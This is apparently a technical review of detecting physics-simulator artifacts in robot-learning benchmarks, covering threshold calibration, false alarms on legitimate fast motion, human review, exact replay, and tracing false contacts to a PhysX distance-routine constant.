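Reference episodes should contain the same objects, contacts and speeds as training. Ward and colleagues warn that their guarantee no longer strictly holds when the data shift, for instance because hardware wears or the environment changes. Training unavoidably shifts the data because every update changes the policy. The reference set should therefore include clumsy and fast motion as well as polished demonstrations, and the designer should treat $\alpha$ as a target rather than a guarantee.

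Demonstrations can contain faults. When Zhou and colleagues ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration of the can task on 60 seeds, 18 runs contained a contact artifact. A speed limit set at the 99th percentile of those runs would be the speed of an ejection, so the check would miss most ejections in training. After they corrected the collision code, only 1 of 60 runs contained an artifact. That run would also have to be excluded from the reference set, because with 60 episodes the top speed in one faulty run can determine the limit.

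Recalibrating automatically on recent training episodes carries a similar risk. If a policy gradually learns to press the peg deeper into the wall, the limit rises with it and the check never triggers. New episodes should enter the reference set only after someone has confirmed they are sound.

### Extrapolating beyond the reference episodes

A very low false-alarm rate would require more trusted episodes than most projects have. One alternative is to fit a curve to the highest values and extrapolate. The usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution, fitted to the amounts by which scores exceed some high value $u$. If a share $\zeta$ of scores lies above $u$, the limit for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is

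$$T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\zeta}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the tail and $\xi$ determines how slowly it thins out.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 values in that tail, or about 1,500 scores in total. With fewer, it uses the plain quantile. It doesn't treat $\alpha$ as a guaranteed false-alarm rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the fit can in principle reach rates below $1/N$ for $N$ reference scores, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

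The uncertainty grows quickly. As a made-up example, suppose that the top 2% of velocity changes in 5,000 trusted episodes are above 0.8 m/s, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 m/s.

| Target false-alarm rate | Limit if $\xi = 0.1$ | Limit if $\xi = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.001% | 3.1 m/s | 6.7 m/s |

With only 100 values in the tail, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.12, so the data can barely distinguish the two columns. The choice between them hardly matters at 0.1%, but at 0.001% the higher limit would miss a typical ejection of the can, which changes its velocity by 4.36 m/s.

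### When the physics step changes

Halving the physics step affects each quantity differently, so a designer can't multiply every limit by the same factor.

| Quantity | Effect of halving the physics step |
|---|---|
| Velocity change per step from gravity or a steady push | Halves |
| Velocity change when a hard contact stops an object in one step | Stays the same |
| Exit speed when the engine removes a given overlap in one step | Roughly doubles |
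| Resting overlap in MuJoCo with a fixed time constant | Stays the same |
| Energy error per step in free fall, semi-implicit Euler | Falls to a quarter |
| Number of steps per episode | Doubles |

SimuGuard scales its velocity-change limit in proportion to the time step, which is right for steady forces. But when a mug lands at 0.3 m/s and stops in one step, its velocity change is below the limit for 4 ms steps and above the limit for 2 ms steps. A check that used only velocity change would therefore falsely flag the landing at 2 ms steps. SimuGuard does not, because it flags an object only if it also keeps moving fast.

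The last row of the table affects any limit the designer sets per step. At one false alarm per 100,000 steps, an episode of 8,000 steps has a 7.7% chance of at least one false alarm. Time windows should be in milliseconds so they cover the same motion at any step size.

Energy limits are hard to rescale by formula alone when the time step changes. In Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's runs of Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, shortening the step from 0.2 to 0.05 s reduced the energy drift by a factor of about 850, so the drift scaled as the step size to the power 4.9. Between 0.05 and 0.01 s, the power was only 3.5. A formula can give a first guess at the new limit, but the designer still has to rerun the reference episodes.

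### Testing against a reference system's own variability

A limit taken from trusted episodes is still a fixed number. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael reject fixed limits for a related task, deciding whether a simulator as a whole contains a fault. They start from polynomial formulas that a correct simulator must satisfy. For Acrobot, these include $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for each joint angle and constant energy when the motor is off. For Reacher, the two-link arm, they include the relation between joint angles and fingertip position. They measure each formula's error and divide it by the typical size of the formula's terms, so that units don't affect the result.

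Their objection to a fixed limit concerns measurement noise. In a clean recording, a correct simulator's residual is close to the limit of numerical precision. Noise raises it by many orders of magnitude, so a limit chosen on clean data would flag a correct simulator, while a limit above the noise would hide small faults. They therefore compare the system under test with a trusted system recorded under the same conditions:

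1. Split each system's recordings into 32 consecutive blocks and compute a residual for every block.
2. Rank all 64 residuals together.
3. Use a Mann–Whitney test to find how likely the tested system's blocks would be to rank so high by chance.
4. Report a violated formula if that probability is below 1% divided by the number of formulas.

The test was tried on 15 faults injected into custom versions of Acrobot and Reacher, with no trained policy involved. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 or gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8. Two were errors in the equations of motion, two were a cruder integrator and a longer time step, and four were errors in the observations, such as swapped entries. Without noise, the test detected all 15 faults, identified the right formulas each time, and gave no false alarms on two correct systems. With noise, it detected 11 and identified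 the right formulas for 10.

Three generic tests that compare the distribution of states did worse in one respect, as they all raised a false alarm on a correct Acrobot that had only started from different random states. This matters for training because a policy that has learned something new also visits different states. A constraint residual should be near zero in any state, so the ranking method suits such residuals better than speeds, which change legitimately with the policy.

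The block test treats the 32 blocks as independent, although each group of four comes from the same trajectory. In 500 comparisons between correct Acrobot systems, its false-alarm rate was 2.6% with noise, against an intended 1%. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested whole trajectories, comparing the observed difference with all 12,870 ways of dividing sixteen trajectories into two groups of eight. The highest false-alarm rate for this test was 1.4%, which is statistically consistent with 1%, and it found 12 of the 15 faults under noise, slightly more than the block test.

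Ranking still requires a fixed threshold. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a consistent difference in the seventeenth significant digit would count as a broken constraint. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore treat residuals below $10^{-8}$ as equal, a value they took from the precision of the observations. Without this floor, the block test's false-alarm rate on noise-free Acrobot recordings rose from zero to 10.2%. Ranks also don't show how serious a fault is. A 30% error in mass and a 0.1% error in gravity produced the same probability, although their residual ratios differed by a factor of about 175, so the ratio is worth logging too.

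The method compares sets of recordings, so it can't identify which episode to drop from a batch. A fixed limit calibrated on whole episodes remains the practical choice for flagging a single episode. The method is more useful before training, for example after an engine update. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael exclude walking and running robots with many contacts, for which they have no suitable formulas.

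### How much the limit mattered on RoboLab

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of SimuGuard with simpler rules on RoboLab evaluation episodes also shows how much depends on the limit. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of real cases flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of real cases missed. F1 therefore counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. A dash in the table marks a figure that Zhou and colleagues don't report.

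| Rule and limit | Episodes flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard, limits fixed in advance | 15.9% | 26% | 84% | 39 |
| Top speed, 1 m/s | 43.1% | 10% | about 88% | about 18 |
| Top speed, same flag rate as SimuGuard | 15.9% | 20% | 65% | 30 |
| Top speed, tuned on the labels | – | – | – | 41 |
| Velocity jump, same flag rate | 15.9% | 19% | 62% | 29 |
| Penetration depth, same flag rate | 15.9% | 13% | 34% | 19 |
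| Penetration depth, tuned on the labels | – | – | – | 22 |

The two approximate values are calculated from the others. SimuGuard's figures imply that about 4.9% of all episodes contained a real artifact, and that the 1 m/s rule correctly flagged about 4.3%.

Changing only the limit raised the speed rule's F1 from about 18 to 41, so using a round number like 1 m/s lost most of the performance the rule could achieve. Replacing the speed rule with the full detector, at the same flag rate, gained only 9 points. Tuning the limit on penetration depth hardly helped, which suggests that depth alone was a poor guide to artifacts on this benchmark at any limit.

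The gap between 41 and 39 doesn't show that the speed rule is better, since only that rule was tuned. SimuGuard's recall is also uncertain because the estimate depends on a single missed artifact, which a reviewer found among 100 unflagged episodes. After weighting, it counts as about 38 misses. One more miss for the same policy would have lowered the estimated recall from 84% to about 72%.

F1 may also be the wrong measure to maximise when the check is used in training. If the code drops every flagged episode, a false alarm removes one valid episode out of thousands, while missing an exploit rewards the policy for it. A designer may therefore prefer a lower limit than the one that maximises F1, unless the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of legitimate motion.

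Zhou and colleagues also tested how sensitive their results were to SimuGuard's six limits. They multiplied each limit separately by 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2, then all six together by 0.75 and 1.5, for a total of 26 settings. The corrected score in the table is the success rate after removing every flagged episode.

| Policy | Episodes flagged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID | 9.6% to 26.7% | 29.0% to 30.6% |
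| GR00T N1.7-DROID | 4.5% to 13.9% | 9.1% to 9.4% |

The scores barely changed because success rates didn't differ enough between flagged and unflagged episodes. With the original limits, $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID succeeded in 21.0% of flagged episodes and 29.9% of the others, so removing a fifth of the episodes raised its score by less than two points. This is reassuring for someone who needs only a benchmark average, but much less so for training, where the code has to act on individual episodes. The strictest and loosest settings flagged about 230 and 640 of this policy's 2,400 episodes.

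Two of the six limits, the minimum speed and the minimum velocity change, accounted for most of the variation in the flag rate. Changing either one alone moved the rate for $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID between about 10% and 25%, while changing either limit for violent contact with a container left it between 20.6% and 21.0%. A designer with few trusted episodes should therefore calibrate these two limits first.

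## False alarms on drops, throws, jumps and impacts

A threshold calibrated on careful manipulation can raise false alarms when a robot drops or throws an object, or jumps. These motions resemble simulator faults because they involve high speeds, sudden stops and energy with no obvious source. Raising the threshold until the false alarms stop would also miss many real faults. It usually works better to estimate how much motion gravity, the robot and any springs could have caused, and to flag only the excess.

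| Legitimate motion | Checks it trips | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Falling object | Speed; velocity change on landing | Gravity alone adds 2.4 m/s over 30 cm |
| Thrown object | Speed | The object keeps the hand's speed after release |
| Hard landing | Velocity change, depth, contact force | A foot stops within milliseconds and presses into the contact |
| Elastic rebound | Velocity change, energy | A spring or soft contact returns stored energy |
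| Object carried in a container | Speed without robot contact | The robot moves the container, which pushes the object |
| Flip or sprint | Joint speed, torque, spin rate | The motors work close to their limits |
| Settling at reset | Depth, velocity change | Objects drop or separate before the policy acts |

### How fast and hard real robots move

A speed limit taken from a robot arm would reject most running. The FR3 arm limits its hand to 3.0 m/s and its joints to at most 5.26 rad/s. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a real 1.8 m tall humanoid at an average of 7.14 m/s over 100 metres. In *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured 10.74 m/s outdoors with BP2, a 36 kg four-legged robot. While in the air, a foot must move faster than the body on average, because it stands still while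 on the ground. If the humanoid's foot spends 30% of each stride on the ground, it must average 10.2 m/s for the rest of the stride.

Leg joints are also much faster than arm joints. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) reports peak hip and knee speeds of 14.3 rad/s for climbing stairs, 16.6 for fast walking and 20.1 for jumping. These figures come from simulations of the Unitree G1, a small humanoid, but the real leg motors in Huang and colleagues' humanoid reach 19.15 rad/s without load.

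A safety margin on torque also causes false alarms. At the highest speed Huang and colleagues tested on hardware, the hip and knee joints worked at about 99% of their torque limits and the ankles at about 90%, so a check that flagged anything above 85% would flag the whole sprint.

A motor's available torque falls as it spins faster, so a check should test torque and speed together. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, used this limit in the simulator:

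$$\tau_{\lim}(v)=\tau_0\,\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{v_2-|v|}{v_2-v_1}\right)\right)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the torque limit at low speed, which differs between driving and braking. The available torque starts to fall at joint speed $v_1$ and reaches zero at $v_2$. With this speed-dependent limit and other changes to training, a real G1 completed 143 of 157 attempts at flips, handsprings, breakdancing and similar motions.

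In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a one-legged hopping robot to do a front flip. A policy trained with fixed torque and speed limits completed the flip in simulation, but failed once the simulator applied the motors' real torque-speed curve. When they trained a policy with that curve, the real robot completed the flip with its motors running close to the limits the curve sets. Fixed limits low enough to exclude the impossible flip would probably have excluded the real one too.

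The check should also use the torque the motor applies rather than the torque commanded by the controller. In *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), the median peak torque commanded for a simulated G1 was 1.3 to 2.1 times the motor limit, depending on the task, although no run exceeded a joint speed limit. The simulated motor delivered its maximum torque, as a real one would.

Landings trigger the test for sudden velocity changes. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a real humanoid that jumps about 10 cm, so its feet land at about 1.4 m/s. A foot that stops within one 4 ms step decelerates at 350 m/s², four times SimuGuard's limit. The same robot bounces off an elastic battery pack on its back when pushed over, so upward motion after an impact can also be legitimate.

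A large impact force can be realistic and still damage the robot. Kang and colleagues estimated that a gear in the real hopper's ankle motor took a peak load of about 21 N·m, and the gear broke on the second landing. A retrained policy that landed on one corner of the foot and then rolled reduced the peak to about 17 N·m and completed eight flips without failure. A designer may want to flag such loads, but under a separate label from impossible physics.

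A check that considers only part of the robot can flag correct motion as impossible. In simulation, the hopper folded its knee in mid-air, which reduced its inertia and sped up its rotation from 7.4 to 10.6 rad/s. With an angular momentum $L$ of 6.0 N·m·s, its rotational energy $\tfrac12 L\omega$ rose from about 22 to 32 J. The knee motor supplied the difference, so an energy check that left out motor work would raise a false alarm. In Tao and colleagues' model of BP2 running at 10 m/s, reversing the thigh takes about 250 N·m, or 2.5 times the motor's peak torque. The motion of the other limbs supplies the rest.

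Springs can have a similar effect. Each of BP2's legs contains two parallel springs, each with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m. If both compress by 3 cm, they store a total of 2.7 J, slightly more than the 2.4 J that the ejected can gained. A limit on power wouldn't separate the two cases either, because one of BP2's hind legs reached 1,765 W, about three times the power of the can's ejection.

Random pushes given to legged robots in training can also trigger the velocity test. Wang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds by changing its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction. SimuGuard's limit is 0.35 m/s per step, so a similar limit on the robot's body would flag many of these pushes unless the check subtracted them.

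### Asking what could have caused the motion

SimuGuard asks about causes in two stages, which examine events that its contact-ejection stage has already confirmed. The gravity stage takes the object's peak speed $v_{\text{peak}}$ in the 0.1 s after the event begins. It also measures the height $\Delta z$ that the object dropped before that peak, looking back at most 0.6 s before the event. The stage keeps the event only if

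$$\frac{v_{\text{peak}}}{\max\left(\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z},\; 0.05\ \text{m/s}\right)} > 1.5.$$

An object that drops 0.30 m can reach $\sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.30} \approx 2.4$ m/s. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a threshold of about 3.6 m/s, and only motion faster than that stays flagged after such a drop. A bottle that lands at 2.4 m/s is no longer flagged because the ratio of its speed to the speed the drop can produce is 1. A can moving at 22 m/s has a ratio of 9 and stays flagged.

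The factor of 1.5 is generous because energy grows with the square of speed, so an object can pass with 2.25 times the energy that gravity supplied. An ejection at 1.57 m/s, the speed of the mug in the failed LIBERO episode, would pass after a drop of only 6 cm. A smaller factor might catch more of these cases, but Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity test didn't vary it.

The stage also ignores any speed the object already had, which matters for throws. Suppose a robot throws a ball horizontally at 3 m/s. After 0.1 s it has dropped 5 cm and hits the rim of a bin, which slows it to 2.5 m/s. The gravity stage permits about 1.5 m/s after a 5 cm drop, so it would keep the flag even though the ball lost speed. A better estimate includes the speed $v_0$ at the start of the period:

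$$v_{\text{allowed}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 + 2g\,\Delta z}.$$

The designer then has to confirm that $v_0$ had a legitimate cause, or one ejection could excuse the next.

The carrier stage handles motion that the robot passes on through another body. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a robot's base shoves a basket of bread across the floor, and the bread moves quickly although no robot link touches it. The stage checks the 40 ms before the event for carriers, meaning bodies that touched both the object and the robot. It keeps the flag only if the object's peak speed was at least 1.5 times the speed of the fastest carrier. If the basket is the fastest carrier and moves at 0.8 m/s, the stage removes the flag for bread that peaked below 1.2 m/s.

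This factor can be too strict for elastic collisions. If a heavy carrier at speed $u$ hits a light object at rest, the object leaves at about $(1+e)u$, where $e$ is the coefficient of restitution, a measure of bounciness from 0 to 1. The object therefore reaches the limit when $e$ is 0.5 or more. Wang and colleagues randomise restitution between 0 and 0.5 during training, so only their highest setting would reach it. Rotation can also cause false alarms. A tray turning at 5 rad/s about its centre moves an object 20 cm away at 1 m/s, even though the tray's centre of mass is still. The check should therefore use the carrier's velocity at the point of contact.

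Zhou and colleagues counted the events left after each stage. All the rows below come from evaluation runs, except the last, which has no policy.

| Scenes (episodes) | Confirmed events | After gravity stage | After carrier stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, dropping bottles into a bin (10) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboTwin, eight tasks (200) | 169 | 22 | 17 |
| RoboTwin, 40 tasks (800) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
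| RoboCasa, 50 tasks (300) | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| RoboDojo, four tasks (40) | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| LIBERO, stored initial states (2,000) | 655 | 650 | 650 |

The gravity stage accounts for nearly all the false alarms removed, including all 20 flags on the bottle task, where falling is expected. The carrier stage removed only five events in total, and removing them didn't change which episodes were flagged. This stage may matter more for mobile robots, which push furniture and containers more often.

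Neither stage removes the flags from LIBERO's initial states, because gravity can't explain the motion of objects that MuJoCo pushes up out of the floor or table. As with penetration depth, the fix is to start the check when the policy takes over, which is after 0.75 s on LIBERO.

### Comparing flags with human judgement

The most favourable review covered RoboTwin's can task. Zhou and colleagues showed five robotics engineers 60 short clips in random order, without saying where each came from. Forty clips centred on detected events, and the other 20 were hard negatives, which resemble faults but which the detector hadn't confirmed. These showed either the fastest object motion in episodes without an event or preliminary flags that the detector later dropped.

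Each engineer rated the clips alone, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 37 of the 40 events physically implausible, a precision of 93%, and none of the 20 hard negatives. They judged that the robot had been acting sensibly before 38 of the 40 events. The sample is small, and the affected can episodes contained about four events each, so some clips may show the same episode. With only 20 hard negatives rated, the true share of implausible clips among such clips could still be as high as 14%.

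The engineers also watched 60 full videos from six other RoboTwin tasks, without knowing the seed or the outcome. The detector agreed with them on 39 videos without the gravity stage and on 58 with it. The comparison somewhat favours the gravity stage, because the engineers had been instructed to ignore objects that fall after release, the kind of motion that stage removes. Still, a detector that disagrees with people on a third of episodes because of falling objects would be of little use.

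One of the researchers watched 100 flagged and 100 unflagged evaluation episodes from each of two benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo. The researcher knew which episodes the detector had flagged, because the questions differed between the two groups. After weighting each kind of flag by how common it was, precision was 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo.

| Benchmark | Kind of flag | Real artifacts among checked flags |
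|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | Robot link involved | 12 of 21 |
| RoboLab | Object against object | 11 of 36 |
| RoboLab | First second of the episode | 1 of 4 |
| RoboLab | Fruit that starts out overlapping its plate | 1 of 24 |
| RoboLab | Sliding shelf rack | 0 of 15 |
| RoboDojo | Depth grew faster than the bodies moved | 15 of 18 |
| RoboDojo | Other deep contact | 9 of 20 |
| RoboDojo | Contact shallower than 3 mm | 8 of 62 |

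On RoboDojo, keeping only the flags with deep contacts raises precision from 30% to 65% and retains 71% of the real artifacts. The detector flagged 416 of 2,880 episodes, of which about 124 probably contained real artifacts. The depth filter would leave roughly 135 flags to review and lose about 36 real cases. The 65% is based on only 38 checked flags, so the true precision could plausibly be between about 47% and 77%.

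In the RoboLab sample, 38 of the 75 false flags come from two features of the scene, the shelf rack and the overlapping fruit. An engineer could correct the fruit's starting position and add a rule for the rack without changing any general threshold. Flags that involve a robot link are harder to interpret, because 3 of 11 were real for one policy, $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID, but 9 of 10 were real for the other, GR00T N1.7-DROID.

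### Why precision fell between benchmarks

The gap in precision probably arises mainly because real faults were much more common on the can task, where 37 of 90 episodes contained a detected artifact, than on RoboLab, where an estimated 4.9% of episodes are faulty. The RoboLab figures imply that SimuGuard flagged 84% of faulty episodes there and about 12% of sound ones. If the same rates applied to a task where 41% of episodes are faulty, precision would be about 83%. The detector could therefore perform equally well on both benchmarks and still show most of this gap. The calculation is rough because the can review judged single events instead of episodes.

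Scene variety also matters, because RoboLab's 120 tasks include more kinds of objects that slide, roll or start out overlapping. The data don't clearly show whether clumsy policies add to the false alarms by knocking things about more. GR00T succeeded in only 8.8% of its RoboLab episodes, compared with 28.1% for $\pi_{0.5}$, yet its flags had higher precision (36% versus 20%).

Part of the gap may come from the labels. A can that leaves its basket at several metres per second looks obviously wrong, but a fruit that the engine pushes gently off its plate may look fine. The fruit's overlap was real, but the reviewer judged the motion plausible in 23 of 24 checked episodes. Precision against human judgement can therefore understate how often a flag marks a real solver error. Whether such small errors matter for training depends on whether they change the reward.

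### Misses among unflagged episodes

The reviewer found one miss in 100 unflagged RoboLab episodes, the remote control stuck to an open gripper, and none in 100 unflagged RoboDojo episodes. Unflagged episodes are so numerous that even a low miss rate can leave many faults undetected.

For $\pi_{0.5}$ on RoboLab, the detector flagged 496 of 2,400 episodes, and about 100 of those flags were probably correct. The one miss was among the 50 unflagged episodes checked for this policy, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate is 10.3%. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 196 artifacts in the 1,904 unflagged episodes, so its recall could be as low as 34%. On RoboDojo, the upper bound is 2.9%, or about 71 missed artifacts compared with 124 caught, so recall there is probably at least 64%.

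Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would take about 299 randomly chosen episodes with no misses. Hard negatives help find faults just below a threshold more efficiently, because the reviewer looks at the fastest unflagged motion first. But a search by speed would probably have missed the remote control, which moved slowly with the hand. A designer should therefore split the review between near-threshold episodes and random ones.

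## Confirming a flag by exact replay and changed solver settings

A flag marks suspicious motion, but neither the flag nor human review establishes whether that motion decided the episode's outcome. An engineer can test this by re-running the episode with the same motor commands and one change to the physics. The comparison is meaningful only if a re-run without the change reproduces the original exactly, because contacts amplify tiny differences. All the replays below use evaluation or scripted runs, and nobody has published a comparable test on training episodes.

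### What to record

Exact replay rebuilds the scene from its seed, the number that fixes its random layout, then applies the recorded motor commands starting at the first physics step, without running the policy again. Zhou and colleagues found that the seed and commands alone were often not enough for an exact replay.

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Seed and software versions | They rebuild the scene |
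| Actuation at every physics step | PhysX needs joint drive targets and forces; MuJoCo needs control inputs, applied forces and mocap poses |
| State that benchmark code writes between steps | A RoboCasa fixture sets its own door joint |
| Solver warm start | The solver begins each step from the previous solution, and LIBERO's robot library overwrites it |
| Initial body poses | LIBERO places fixtures with an unseeded random generator |
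| Values outside the physics that the success check reads | RoboTwin checks how far the robot was told to open its gripper |

A replay can fail to be exact if a single item is missing. All 400 LIBERO episodes replayed exactly with the warm start, but none of the 33 replayed without it did. When Zhou and colleagues left out RoboTwin's gripper command, 5 of 12 failed bowl-stacking episodes no longer ended with their recorded outcome. MuJoCo's *Simulation* explains that the warm start has a negligible direct effect on the physics, but many systems amplify small differences exponentially.

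The cost of recording varies between simulators. SAPIEN is the PhysX-based simulator under RoboTwin.

| Simulator | Added time per physics step | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAPIEN | 7.5–11.6 ms | 85–105 bytes per step |
| MuJoCo, on LIBERO | 2.8 ms | 659 bytes per step; 23% more running time |
| Isaac Sim | 6.9–18.4 ms | 3–7% of the episode's running time |

A RoboTwin failure lasts about 25,000 steps on average, so its recording takes 2 to 3 MB. At the same size per step, 4,096 parallel training environments with 4 ms steps would produce about 100 MB per simulated second. A training loop could hold each recording in memory and write it to disk only if a check flags the episode.

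### Why restoring a saved state fails in PhysX

PhysX can't reliably restart from a state saved just before the suspicious moment if bodies are touching, although this would be quicker than replaying the whole trajectory. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, the engine keeps internal contact data across steps and can't currently save it, so NVIDIA advises restarting from the beginning. When Zhou and colleagues restored states during contact, the trajectories drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres in SAPIEN. In Isaac Sim, they were 0.2 to 1 mm apart after 500 steps.

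The lost data can include the cause of the fault. In the episode where the can reached 22 m/s, the false contact depended on an intermediate result that PhysX's distance routine had stored five steps earlier. Writing the can's pose back unchanged clears such data, and doing only this just before the ejection removed the artifact in 6 of 9 episodes. An engineer who restored a saved state and changed a setting at the same time might credit the setting for an improvement that came from the restore.

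Other engines can resume during contact. MuJoCo defines an integration state that contains every input to the next step, including the warm start. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes checkpoints that also store contacts and solver caches, so a restored scene continues bit for bit. Saving these checkpoints at every step slows large batches considerably, and the simulator's lighter in-memory snapshot omits the solver caches.

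According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, Isaac Lab guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and simulator version, and changing simulation parameters during a GPU run can reorder calculations and make trajectories diverge. NVIDIA guarantees identical PhysX behaviour only for the same objects, created in the same order, so an engineer may have to replay a whole parallel batch to reproduce one episode from it.

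Exact replay worked on nearly everything Zhou and colleagues tried. Replays matched the originals for 96 RoboTwin failures with 2.42 million physics steps, 13 RoboDojo episodes, 110 RoboLab episodes, and 25 RoboTwin episodes replayed on another machine. Three replays of a RoboTwin cabinet task diverged before the engineers had changed anything, and Zhou and colleagues left them out of the counts.

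### Changing one setting before the artifact

The test of cause has three steps:

1. Replay the episode up to 0.1 s before the first artifact, and confirm that every state matches the recording.
2. Change one solver setting.
3. Continue with the recorded commands, and let the benchmark's own success check score the result.

The switch has to come late because a solver setting also affects ordinary contacts, such as the grasp. When Zhou and colleagues capped the depenetration velocity from the first step, the two LingBot-VA can-task failures that had no artifact also turned into successes, so a replay with the setting changed from the start can't show that an artifact decided the outcome.

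With the late switch, they compared four changes on the 21 can-task failures that contained an artifact. The speeds are medians over these failures and the 16 successes with an artifact.

| Change | Failures that passed | Peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Contact offset reduced from 10 to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |
| Depenetration capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
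| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

A changed outcome is weak evidence by itself. With more solver iterations, more than half the failures passed even though the can still flew off at high speed. In another test, 10 of the 21 failures passed when LingBot-VA took over from the replay one second before the artifact and chose new actions under unchanged physics. Many of these episodes evidently change outcome after almost any disturbance. The results with the cap and the smaller offset are more convincing because the can also stayed slow.

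NVIDIA's official advice is that more velocity iterations may help when overlapping objects explode. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that the ejections became faster when they raised velocity iterations from 1 to 8 and position iterations from 10 to 32. Because they changed both settings together, their test doesn't isolate the effect of velocity iterations.

### Lost successes and unearned ones

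For the main result, Zhou and colleagues capped only the ejected object's depenetration velocity, at 1 m/s, from 0.1 s before the first artifact to 0.2 s after it. They applied the cap to all 59 LingBot-VA episodes with an artifact on the five RoboTwin tasks where ejections were most common. With the cap, 21 of the 40 episodes that had originally failed succeeded, and 10 of the 19 that had originally succeeded failed.

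Those 10 successes matter most for training, because each would have given the policy a reward it had not earned. The benchmark counted them as correct, but the same actions failed once the engine no longer threw the object. An engineer who replayed only failures would have found the 21 lost successes but missed these 10.

The number 10 could be slightly too high. The evaluator stops an episode at its first success, so the recording contains no later commands. A policy that was about to place the object properly could not finish in the replay.

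As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the same cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, when the gripper first touched an object. No outcome changed. Since 123 of the controls were successes, this is good evidence that the cap rarely turns a success into a failure. The evidence is much weaker that it rarely turns a failure into a success, because only 10 controls were failures and the true rate of such accidental rescues could still be as high as about 28%. The controls also tested the cap during the grasp, whereas most ejections happen when the object meets its container.

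The short cap addresses only the first ejection, but affected episodes with the can contained about four events each. When the cap covered every body until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 episodes that had failed now passed, and 9 of the 19 that had succeeded now failed. But the longer a changed setting stays on, the less certain it is that the first artifact was responsible for the original outcome.

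Of the 16 scripted can-task demonstrations that had failed with an artifact, 13 passed under the same method, with the cap on from 0.1 s before the artifact until the end.

### Tracing the false contact to one constant

A cap treats the symptom but not the cause, which is the fixed triangle threshold in GJK, PhysX's distance routine. Zhou and colleagues found the cause by narrowing down what had to change for the false contact to disappear. They reran the simulation from one step before the artifact and found that clearing the stored contact data removed the overlap. They then ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded poses, and it returned the same false contact.

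In PhysX 5.3.1, GJK discards a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ as too thin to use when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7},$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so it shrinks with the fourth power of its size. A right triangle with two 18 mm sides already falls below the threshold, though nothing is wrong with its shape. In the episode with the 22 m/s can, GJK returned a distance of 26.95 mm for pieces 21.1 mm apart, and PhysX then reported them as overlapping by 27.5 mm.

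PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to $2^{-46}$, so it rejects right triangles only when their sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues tested the two relevant differences between the versions separately on four false contacts from the can task. The new triangle code removed all four, while a correction to how the routine measures the second shape removed none. This is strong evidence that the threshold caused the false contacts, since the test isolates one constant. Users who install the latest simulator may still not get the fix, because SAPIEN 3.0.3 bundles PhysX 5.3.1.

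### What the repair changed

Zhou and colleagues changed the constant in a copy of SAPIEN's library and let LingBot-VA attempt the five tasks again, choosing new actions as it went. They also tried two workarounds that don't require rebuilding the engine.

| Engine | Successes in 100 episodes | Episodes with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 89 | 12 |
| Contact offset of 1 mm | 95 | 6 |
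| Contact data not stored between steps | 97 | 3 |
| Smaller threshold | 98 | 0 |

The repair made no real difference on 39 other tasks, where successes went from 721 to 719 in 780 episodes. On the five tasks, a second policy, HyVLA, rose from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

The repair also seemed to bring the policies' ranking in simulation closer to their ranking on a real robot. Zhou and colleagues ran five models in both engines and fine-tuned each on demonstrations for a real two-armed robot.

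| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

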